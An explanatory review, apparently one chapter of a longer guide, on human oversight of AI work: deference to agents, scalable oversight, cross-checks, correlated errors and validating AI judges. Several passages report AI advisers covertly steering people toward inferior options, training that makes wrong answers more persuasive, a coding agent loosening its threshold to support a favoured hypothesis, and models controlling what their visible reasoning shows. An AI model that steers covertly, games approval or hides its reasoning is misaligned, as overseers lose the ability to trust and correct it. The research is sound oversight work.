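For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for its side, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

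On the four analytical choices, the analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The study's main measure was the percentage of analysts who chose an option when their agent favoured it, minus the percentage who chose it when their agent favoured the alternative. If these were 86% and 14%, the difference would be 72 percentage points. The table gives this and the other registered results, with p as the probability of a difference at least this large if the agent's position had no effect.

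| Outcome | Effect of the agent's side | p |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| Abandoning a position already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |

Analysts who had already taken a position gave it up 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. The agent stated its position first on 77% of the decisions, and on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

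The direct effect on the recommendation was much weaker and could be due to chance. In a choice between two options, 17 points would correspond to following the agent about 58% of the time. The trial was also less able to detect an effect on the recommendation, because each analyst made only one recommendation but four analytical choices.

The earlier choices may have shaped the recommendation more than the agent's advice on it did. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. With 50 analysts, the gain is about ten correct predictions at most, so the 82% is a rough figure. But the mechanism is simple, since an analyst who accepts a measure that raises the estimate from 2% to 5% no longer needs persuading to recommend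 expansion.

KIberblick points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration stops researchers from choosing whichever measure gives the best result, and registering late weakens that protection. The delay casts little doubt on a randomised difference of 72 points. It would matter more if Herdağdelen and colleagues had claimed an effect on the recommendation, but they report that result as not significant.

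### What the analysts said about their choices

When the analysts justified their decisions afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, adds that six participants guessed the study was about AI's influence, but none suspected a coin flip.

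The analysts may have been aware of the influence even where they did not mention it. People who have to justify a choice usually give their reasons, not the name of whoever first suggested them. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or went along without being convinced. The distinction makes little difference to an organisation that relies on written justifications, because a justification can be sound and sincere and still not show whether its author weighed the alternative.

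People did this long before AI agents existed. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents, who averaged seven to nine years of experience, let the listed price influence their valuations as much as students did. The students admitted it, while the estate agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property and their own judgement. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that experience, education and trust in AI also made no reliable difference to how far analysts followed the agent in Anthropic's trial. However, a trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

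The 86% may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers told the agent to take a side and the analysts knew the method but not farming. An experienced farm economist might have had firmer views on how to measure productivity. But ordinary agents are not neutral either. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

### Whether following the agent is a failure of review

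The analysts did nothing wrong by the measures used for heart labels. Both options were defensible, the agent's arguments were honest, and a person with no view of her own loses little by accepting a reasonable suggestion. Colleagues also persuade one another this way. No group in the trial received the suggestions from a colleague, so the trial cannot show that people defer more to an AI than to a colleague.

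The analysts who used an agent also seem to have made fewer outright mistakes. Of the 61 people recruited, 11 chose to work without AI. IT之家 reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of their analyses (about 6 of 11), compared with 6% of those done with the agent (about 3 of 50). It also reports a median time of 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with the agent. The difference in flaw rates is too large to put down to chance, but people who decline an AI agent may differ in skill or care from those who accept one. A manager who sees only the 86% figure might ban the agent and end up with more faulty analyses.

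Still, a board that hires an analyst expects her to choose the measure for a reason related to the board's aims. In the trial, a coin flip usually determined the measure. The analyst's signature correctly showed that a competent person had found the analysis acceptable, but it did not show that she had exercised independent judgement, and she would probably have signed the opposite analysis too.

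The harm is greater when many people use the same agent. Suppose one method overestimates an effect by 2 points and another underestimates it by 2 points. If ten analysts each choose a method at random, the errors partly cancel, and their average will typically be off by about 0.6 points. If all ten use an agent that chooses the first method, every estimate is 2 points too high, and so is the average. Their agreement would look reassuring, and a noise audit would find almost no noise. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of this kind of false consensus. In a post about its survey of 1,260 social scientists, Anthropic raised a similar concern that their field could come to reflect the analytical habits of a few systems.

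A reviewer who follows the agent may therefore still have done her job, if the organisation wanted her to keep out errors. But if it wanted a second, independent view, it did not get one, and it can find this out only by asking her what she considered and rejected. This is worth doing only for choices that would change the conclusion. If both measures of productivity put the farms well above 4%, for example, it makes little difference who chose between them.

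### When the reviewer could not have done the work

Unlike the cardiologist, a non-expert reviewer cannot make an unaided reading to compare with the model's. Researchers on scalable oversight, who study how a weaker judge can supervise a more capable AI model, have tested what such reviewers can achieve, with discouraging results for the simplest methods.

*Confirmation bias* describes a preliminary experiment with 192 people recruited online. Each answered four questions, each with two possible answers, on subjects such as contract law, surgery and Lojban (an invented language), after talking to a language model. The model alone was right 75% of the time and the people it assisted were right 69% of the time, so they must have overturned at least 8% of its correct answers. Another group, who first read the model's arguments for both answers, scored 73%, which was not significantly different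 from the model alone. But the longer version of the paper reports that seeing both sides improved accuracy where the model was wrong.

The main experiment gave reviewers better conditions. It recruited 106 British freelancers, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They read a long answer from GPT-4 to each question and could research it online. GPT-4 also guided half of the reviewers by suggesting questions whose answers might expose a mistake. This guidance had no overall benefit, though the experiment was designed to detect a gain of about four correct answers in 48 and could have missed a smaller one.

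More worryingly, people in both groups became more confident in the model's answers after looking things up, even when the answers were wrong. They knew the model was usually right, so they may have searched for support and stopped once they found it. Giving a non-expert more time and internet access is therefore not enough.

An influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues had a more hopeful result, as people talking to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed the 2022 data on factual questions and found that people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages (4.5 on average, against 5.6) and that those who had sent none did best. Harder questions probably prompt longer conversations, so this does not show that talking to the model did harm. But it is consistent with people answering the questions they know and accepting the model's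 answer to the rest.

That strategy can look like successful oversight. Suppose a reviewer knows the answer to 30% of questions, the model is right on 70%, and the two are independent. Together they get:

**0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 79%**

This is better than either could do alone, but she catches no errors on the 70% of questions whose answers she does not know. If a newer model correctly answers every question she can, her review adds nothing. Tests of non-expert review should therefore compare it with accepting every answer, and count separately the cases in which the reviewer had no knowledge of her own.

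Seeing an answer also makes people less willing to admit that they cannot judge it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people could answer difficult questions or decline. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With AI available, people almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Accuracy fell partly because all the advice was wrong, but the reluctance to decline would be a problem in any reviewer. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes reduced that reluctance but did not remove it. A "cannot judge" option will therefore help only if the clinic treats it as a proper outcome and sends the work to somebody else.

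### When training rewards persuasion

Developers often train models by rewarding answers that people rate highly. In 2024 Wen and colleagues found that this can make wrong answers more convincing. After a model was trained this way, people with limited time approved its wrong answers more often, although it had not become better at the task. Nobody had instructed the model to mislead, but the training rewarded any answer that reviewers approved, including answers with errors they could not recognise.

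Later work has tested AI advisers that steer people on purpose. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated their options in financial and emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an option that the researchers had designed to be inferior. These advisers multiplied the odds that people would prefer it by about five to eight. Between 76% and 87% of the people they advised still called them helpful.

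The decisions were everyday ones, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and the participants were not professional reviewers. But the result weakens the case for monitoring AI work by asking users whether they are satisfied, which is a popular method.

### Reviewing a long task

An agent may spend hours on a task and take hundreds of steps, but the reviewer often sees little more than its final summary. She is then checking the agent's own account of its work.

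The important choices may be hard to find in that account. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while the agent made most of the decisions about how to do it. In the farming task, choosing a comparison method or a weighting looks like a decision about how to do the work, but it could reverse the recommendation.

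Delegating more can also produce work that looks finished but is invalid. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) report on 20 professionals who used the same agent to complete a data-science test that a large US company uses in hiring. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined each one, and they completed less of the test. The study had only 20 participants, who chose how much to delegate, so it cannot show that delegation caused the invalid work, but it does show why the amount completed is a poor measure of success.

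A summary can mislead even when every number in it is correct. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found that a prompt pushing one coding agent to support a hypothesis hardly changed its estimates but almost completely changed its conclusions. In one run, the agent loosened its threshold to count a result with p = 0.10 as support. A reviewer who recalculated the estimates would have found nothing wrong. Agents also differed in which modelling decisions they changed under this pressure, so knowing one agent's habits would be little help in checking another.

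Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and a reviewer can read it for signs of trouble, though it is becoming less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute also found that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning, so it is still worth reading. A reviewer can investigate any shortcut she finds in the reasoning, but she learns little from finding none.

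People can and do stop agents' work at checkpoints. In the social science pipeline described earlier, the lead researcher refused to approve a flawed study. She could do so because the process paused at the design stage, when the flaw was visible and nobody had yet built anything on it. A reviewer who sees only the final report has to reconstruct the design first, and would be rejecting finished work.

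### What a reviewer can still check

Before the agent starts, the manager can write down the question, the measure of success and the result that would lead her to continue the service. This limits the choices the agent can make unnoticed. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), an agent analysed whether an exposure affected disease. The share of runs reaching a given conclusion differed by 88 percentage points depending on whether the conclusion fitted or contradicted prior beliefs about the exposure. The gap fell to 72 points when the instructions stated exactly which effect to estimate, and to 54 when they also identified the variables that described events after the exposure, such as medication. Adjusting for such events can remove part of the effect being measured. More than half of the gap remained, so clear instructions do not replace a check of the result.

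The manager should also write down which way she leans and why. Like the cardiologist's provisional answer, the note may not stop her from giving way, but it lets her check later whether a new fact justified the change.

When the work comes back, she can ask for a list of its assumptions, each with the alternative that a competent analyst might have chosen. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, suggests putting this request in the agent's standing instructions, and wants to know how the conclusions would change under the alternatives before he puts his name to an analysis. An agent can usually rerun its analysis quickly. Suppose the clinic will continue the appointments if they reduce admissions by at least 3%, and the agent reports these estimates:

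| Comparison | All patients | Only patients who used the service |
|---|---|---|
| With the year before | 1.5% | 4% |
| With a neighbouring clinic | 2% | 5% |

The decision depends on the choice of patients but not on the choice of comparison, so the manager can leave the comparison to the agent. She can choose the patients without statistics, because that choice depends on whether the clinic is paying for a benefit to its whole population or to the people who come in. If she had seen only the 5%, she would not have known that there was a choice to make. Four such choices would give 16 combinations, which would still fit in a readable table. But the table can include only the alternatives that someone thought of, so a person who knows the subject should look through the list of assumptions.

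Sources and intermediate results are easier to check than the whole analysis. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, gives examples of what to look for. In a literature review, the agent may have overlooked conflicting evidence or cited papers that do not support its claims. In a data analysis, the reviewer needs to know which methods the agent used, which files it opened and whether the results are reproducible.

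A manager without programming skills can check part of the agent's work. She can open five citations chosen at random and check that each source contains the claim it is cited for. If the clinic had 12,000 visits last year and the final analysis contains 9,400, she can ask what happened to the other 2,600. She can also pick ten patients and compare their entries in the agent's table with their files. These checks won't show whether the statistical model suits the data. She needs a statistician to judge that, but the statistician may need only an hour to review the method and code if the manager has already settled what the analysis is for.

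She can also ask for the strongest case against the recommendation. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the agent seldom explained why a competent person might choose the other option, and the analysts seldom asked. The experiment in which people read arguments for both answers gives some reason to think this helps when the model is wrong. It is safer to ask for the opposing case in a fresh session that has the data but not the first conclusion. If she uses a separate AI critic, she also has to consider how independent it is.

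If the manager finds that the opposing case is about as strong as the original, she should not sign the recommendation as though the analysis had settled the matter. She can report both estimates to whoever pays for the appointments, identify the choice that makes them differ, and say which estimate she prefers and why.

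## Organising cross-checks between people and AI

In a cross-check, people and AI systems judge the same work and someone compares their answers. This deliberately duplicates effort, unlike the division of labour that was associated with better results in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues collected. The duplication is worth the extra work only if one party finds errors that the other misses.

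Statistical cross-validation has a similar name to cross-checking, but it measures how well a model predicts labels for recordings it was not trained on. A developer splits a set of labelled recordings into, say, five parts, trains the model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Nobody gives a second opinion on any recording, so a wrong label is treated as correct throughout.

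A clinic can organise a cross-check in four ways:

| Arrangement | Steps | What each party sees | Who settles a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel readings | The cardiologist and the model each label the recording, and software then compares the labels | The trace and the patient's details, but not the other's label | Someone who gave neither answer |
| AI proposes, person checks | The model labels the recording, and the cardiologist accepts or changes the label | She sees the trace and the label; the model gets nothing from her | The cardiologist |
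| Person proposes, AI checks | The cardiologist records a finding and a plan, the AI raises an alert if something looks wrong, and she responds | The AI receives her notes; she sees its alert | The cardiologist, or a colleague if the alert is serious |
| AI critic | One model produces a piece of work, a second lists possible faults, and a person inspects both | The critic receives the work but not the first model's reasoning; the person sees the work and the list | The person |

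### When two checkers miss the same errors

Suppose two checkers each miss 40% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. But some errors are hard for everyone, and then the joint figure is higher. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a general formula, in which p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses:

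**both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]**

If two checkers each miss 40% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, then 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 28% of errors get past both. The second checter catches only 30% of what the first one missed, half the 60% it would catch if the misses were independent.

Copying is the simplest cause of correlated misses. If the second checker copies the first one's verdict half the time and otherwise judges independently, their misses correlate at 0.5. AI models copy too. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI was far more likely to list all of a physician's diagnoses when it had already received them. A shared adviser can have the same effect. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes four people who rated a conference paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers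 had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower spread could easily be due to chance, but it is also what one would expect if the critique had anchored all four.

Two AI models can also make the same errors without communicating, because they learned from similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. Adding models therefore helps less than their number suggests. Gorbett and colleagues cite work in which a panel of nine leading AI judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

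Choosing a checker from another model family is common advice, and it makes the two models' errors less correlated. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge the same true and false statements, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors correlated at 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false statements that both models in a pair accepted hardly changed, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second method of reading the verdicts, this share was slightly higher across families.

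By the formula, if both checkers have miss rates of 40%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint misses from 24.6% to 22.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a second checker that misses 30% reduces them to 20.1%. A clinic choosing an AI checker should therefore give accuracy priority over model family.

A person and an AI may be a better pair than two AIs. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which the errors of physicians and models differed more than the errors of different models did. However, it also cites a 1986 experiment in which researchers ran a million tests on 27 versions of a program, each written separately by different people. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because some inputs were hard for every programmer.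 Similarly, breast tumours that radiologists find difficult are often difficult for AI too.

### Parallel readings

Parallel readings protect independence best, because each party commits to an answer before learning the other's. The extra work comes when the answers differ.

Breast screening has the best evidence, because two people already read each mammogram and an AI model can replace one of them. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* calculated the effect of this replacement using past examinations. Human readings before arbitration fell by 46.4%, but arbitration readings, in which experts settle disagreements, rose by 60.3%. Total reading time fell by 32.1%, counting each arbitration reading as five ordinary ones. Detection rose from 8.7 to 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women at centres that arbitrate every proposed recall. The person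 and the AI still missed 40 cancers that two people had found.

An arbiter can also reject the AI's useful findings. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases from a set of 50,000 women. An AI and one person, followed by arbitration, did no worse than two people, within the study's 5% margin. The arbiters dismissed many of the AI's false alarms, but they also dismissed its flags for some women whose cancer appeared later, between screening rounds or at the next one. A second, different reader is most useful for these cancers, but an arbiter who cannot see what the AI flagged has little reason to believe it.

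Before adopting a model, a clinic can measure how far its errors overlap with those of its own staff. Amoei and colleagues propose recording the clinician's unaided answer, running a fixed version of the model on the same information, and scoring both against reference answers. Their invented example has 1,000 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
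| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases. They are both wrong in 15, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.10. When errors are rare, even a weak correlation can double the number that neither party catches.

Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a pair if its joint errors exceed, for example, 1.2 times the number expected if the errors were independent. This is too strict to be practical, because by their calculation a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. A clinic could instead cap joint errors at, for example, 3% of cases. In the example the rate is 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 2.5%, so 1,000 cases are enough to show that the pair stays below that cap. Serious errors need a lower cap and a larger audit.

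### When one party checks the other

Usually the AI proposes and a person checks, an arrangement with the weaknesses described earlier. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system that rates teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the errors planted in its ratings and with 10% of the correct ratings. If every disagreement led to a change, this check would reduce errors only where more than 18.5% of the AI's ratings were wrong. The experts noticed 55% of errors that were four points off, but only 29% of those that were two points off. They rarely revised their own ratings, so the AI's correct ratings had little influence on them.

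The roles can also be reversed, so that the person does the work first and the AI looks for mistakes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial of this arrangement in ordinary care. At 16 Kenyan clinics, 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) treated 9,691 patients. Half of the officers, chosen at random, had a language model that read their notes as they wrote and raised a red alert when something looked wrong or harmful.

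Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the records judged that officers with the AI wrote better notes and more often chose an appropriate treatment. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the AI and 2.0% of patients whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore does not show that patients recovered more often with the AI, though failures were so rare that it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

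One reason may be that the officer who made an error also decided whether to fix it, so detecting it did little good. A panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the AI's outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response justified in only 28.4% of cases. If an officer rejects a serious alert, the clinic could send it to a colleague.

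An AI check can also introduce errors. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 records from the same clinics in 2024. The AI fully removed a risk from the officer's notes in 118 cases, but it made harmful suggestions in 115, and 67 of these suggestions ended up in the final record. The risks removed and the harmful suggestions added may not have been equally serious.

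A second study of the Kenyan system, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), found that in visits with many alerts, there were fewer treatment errors when officers could see the alerts. GPT-4.1 identified the errors for that comparison, so one AI model was used to measure the effect of another. One officer said the tool "acts like a consultant in the room". Another complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

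The largest gains come from studies that leave out the AI's errors. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, asked 231 Turkish physicians to look for collapsed lungs on 20 X-rays, first alone and then with an AI's marks. After they saw the marks, the share of subtle cases in which they either spotted the collapse or ordered a CT scan rose from 54.8% to 85.0%. Because every AI output in the study was correct, the result is evidence that physicians will act on a good second reader, but not a measure of how often they would follow mistaken marks.

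### AI critics and second models

An AI critic is most useful to a person who could not find the faults alone. Here one AI looks for faults in another AI's work and a person decides which of the reported faults are real, whereas in the Kenyan clinics the AI checked a person's work.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether the critic should be a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), and Song planted five errors in each, 150 in all. Claude then reviewed the items in a fresh session, without the conversation that had produced them, and GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed them too. A program compared the reviewers' findings with the list of planted errors.

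| Reviews | Planted errors matched |
|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 of 150 (37.3%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Two by Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair found 21 more errors than two reviews by Claude, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But both reviewers in the pair missed the same 65 of the 150 errors. If their misses had been independent, they would both have missed about 54. The formula gives a correlation of 0.31 between their misses.

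The study does not show that the gain came from using different models. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, at 52.4% against 56.6% on the 29 pieces for which both were available, and that difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The 56.7% is also the highest figure for any combination of runs, and other mixed pairs matched as little as 44.7%. The matching program may also have favoured GPT-5.4, because it relied partly on shared words and the planted errors were described in Korean, while 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in that run were in English.

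AI reviewers also produce false positives. On average, only 29% of GPT-5.4's findings and 32% of Claude's matched a planted error. Some of the rest may have been real faults that nobody had planted, but Song did not check them by hand. About 9% of the other models' unmatched findings appeared to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and most of these claimed that a real tool or feature did not exist. Severity ratings did little to help sort the findings, as the models other than Claude marked 70% of their matched findings as major or critical, but also 55% of the unmatched ones. A person who relies on such a reviewer has to investigate several findings for each one that turns out to be right.

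Pooling reviews from several AI systems catches more errors than relying on one. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, while together they caught 93. Litvak did not count false positives, which also accumulate when reviews are pooled, and real papers may contain different kinds of error from those planted.

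All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Song's reviewers also did badly when something was missing. GPT-5.4 found 58% of factual errors but only 21% of missing functions. A person can compensate by listing what the work should contain before reading it, then checking that each item is there.

It is harder to show that critics improve people's final judgements. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) first asked people for their own answers, so that knowledge they already had would not count as a benefit of the debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. Accuracy on related topics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the paper reports as a carry-over of the benefit,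 but the p-value was 1.0, so the rise is not evidence of one. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved in some settings and got worse in others.

Authors seem to value AI critics of their drafts. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) cites trials at two 2026 computer science conferences in which 92.1% of participants found the feedback helpful, and 35.4% of those with theoretical papers found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Both figures are self-reported, but the second is stronger evidence because a gap that takes that long to fix is probably real.

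Wu's tool runs about ten AI reviewers separately, each with a different profile, then groups similar comments and ranks them higher if several reviewers made them. Running the reviewers separately prevents them from copying each other, but if the same model plays all of them, they may agree because they make the same error.

### Checking an AI judge against people

An AI judge is a language model that grades outputs, usually because there are too many for people to read. It needs validation like any other model. Where no correct answer exists, the natural test is to compare how well the judge agrees with people to how well people agree with each other.

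VERA-MH is a test of how safely chatbots respond to users who may be at risk of suicide. One AI model plays the user, and another judges the conversation. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked the judge against six clinicians, three of whom rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.77 to 0.82 between their majority rating and four AI judges.

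The AI judges may look slightly better than the clinicians because a majority rating contains less noise than one clinician's rating and is easier to agree with. When Bentley and colleagues treated GPT-4o as a fourth rater alongside the individual clinicians, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone.

The overall figure also does not show the errors that matter most. The judges recognised only 77% to 85% of the behaviour that most of the clinicians rated as potentially very harmful. GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians' majority ranged from 0.71 to 0.92, depending on which chatbot's conversations it rated. Its agreement with itself over five runs was 0.98, which shows consistency but not accuracy. Spring Health, which developed VERA-MH, employed the clinicians, and the study tested an earlier version of the system.

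The design of the questions probably helped. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence of up to 35 narrow questions, mostly with yes-or-no answers, starting with the most serious faults. The first fault found determines the rating for that aspect of safety, so a developer can see which answer led to the rating. Belli and colleagues report that this structure made both clinicians and AI judges more consistent.

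*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces a yes-or-no test of whether an AI can take a person's place. An agreement coefficient does not settle this question. The test needs at least three people who have judged the same 50 to 100 items. It leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the AI matches the remaining people at least as well as the person left out does.

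Suppose Anna, Ben and a third doctor, Carla, each pass or fail the same 100 letters. To test the AI against Anna, the clinic compares both with Ben and Carla:

1. The AI and Anna match the other two equally well on 65 letters, the AI matches them better on 20, and Anna does on 15. The AI is therefore at least as good on 85 letters and Anna on 80.
2. Because the AI is cheaper, the clinic allows it a handicap of, say, 10 percentage points. A paired t-test then asks whether the AI's 85% is reliably above Anna's 80% minus 10. Here p is about 0.007, so the AI wins against Anna.
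3. The clinic repeats this for Ben and Carla and corrects for having run three tests. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of the people, which here means two of the three.

At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets Calderon and colleagues tried. A typical model would not necessarily pass, as a newer version of the test shows. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces one human answer per item with the AI's and measures whether agreement falls. Each item still needs at least three human answers, but the people giving them can differ from item to item, which suits a clinic where whoever is free reads the next recording. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth. If alpha among the doctors is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha with the AI included has to stay reliably above 0.56.

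Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets and found that about 100 items are often enough. The models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations, or 47% when each used its best instructions. Results depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one task is weak evidence that a model will pass on another. A clinic that tries several versions of the instructions should use one set of items to choose among them and a second set to run the test. Otherwise, it may choose instructions that scored well by chance.

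Passing means only that the AI is about as good as a typical member of the group. If all the doctors overlook the same fault, an AI that overlooks it too will pass easily. Omar and colleagues also warn that an AI can pass while disagreeing with a dissenting minority.

Even a judge that fails the test can help to estimate an average, if people label a random sample to correct it. This method is called prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula, which in words is:

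**corrected rate = AI's rate on all outputs − (AI's rate − people's rate) on the labelled sample**

Suppose the AI judge passes 80% of 10,000 letters. Doctors mark a further 200 drawn at random from the same source and pass 152 (76%), while the AI passes 166 of the same 200 (83%). The AI's pass rate is 7 points too high on these letters, so the 80% is corrected to 73%. If the AI wrongly passed 18 of the 200 letters and wrongly failed 4, the margin of error would be about 4.6 points. The doctors' 200 marks alone would give 76%, with a margin of 5.9 points. Without the AI, the doctors would need to mark nearly 340 letters to reach a margin of 4.6 points.

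The correction is right on average however biased the judge is, but a poor judge can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human marks alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a refinement that gives an unhelpful judge less weight. The method can still do badly with very few human marks, and the paper's software does not report results based on fewer than 15. The correction applies only to the average, so the clinic still does not know which letters the AI has wrongly passed.

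### Settling disagreements

A clinic should choose its rule for disagreements before the first one arises, because each rule favours a different kind of error.

| Rule | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A senior reviewer sees both answers and decides | The choice involves policy or responsibility | She may favour the answer she sees first, or the human one |
| A third person judges without seeing either answer | The existing information should be enough | It takes a full extra reading, and people tend to miss the same things |
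| Someone obtains further evidence | A new fact could settle the question | It costs time and money |
| The more cautious answer stands | Caution is cheap and a missed fault is dangerous | It lets through every false alarm |

Amoei and colleagues recommend an independent second clinician, because always deferring to one party would gradually destroy the independence that makes the comparison useful. But if the second clinician casts the deciding vote between the first clinician and the AI, the two clinicians may share a blind spot and outvote the AI on the cases where it had something to add. Further evidence, such as a repeat recording or a blood test, can show that both clinicians were wrong. In written work, the equivalent is looking up the disputed fact in its source.

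The cautious rule can do less harm than a third reader. In the audit of 1,000 cases, the clinician and the model disagreed on 140. Suppose the labels were for heart disease and 30 of those 140 patients had it. Treating all 140 as abnormal would cause 110 needless appointments and miss none of the 30. A third reader who is right 70% of the time on these difficult recordings would cause only 33 needless appointments but miss 9 patients. If a missed case does ten times as much harm as a needless appointment, the third reader's errors do 123 units of harm and the cautious rule's do 110. The third reader does less harm only if she is right more than about 73% of the time. The rule would work badly for a choice between two risky treatments, because neither is clearly the cautious one.

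Whichever rule it uses, the clinic should record whether the model or the cardiologist turned out to be right in each disagreement. If the model is right in most disagreements about one type of recording, the cardiologists may need training on that type, and if it is wrong in most of them, the clinic may need to stop using the model for those recordings.

### What agreement is worth

The two parties agree on most cases, and nobody checks those cases further. In the audit, they agreed on 860 cases and were both wrong on 15 of them, or 1.7%. The model's own error rate was much higher, at 7.5%, so agreement between independent judges is evidence that they are right, but only about half as strong as it would be if their errors were unrelated.

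Now suppose the cardiologist sees the model's label first and adopts it in half of the 140 cases where she would have disagreed. She and the model then agree on 930 cases instead of 860. She abandons 40 wrong answers and 30 correct ones, so her own accuracy rises from 90.5% to 91.5%. A manager would see both measures improve, but the number of wrong labels on which she and the model agree triples from 15 to 45, and all 45 would get through even if a third reader settled every remaining disagreement correctly.

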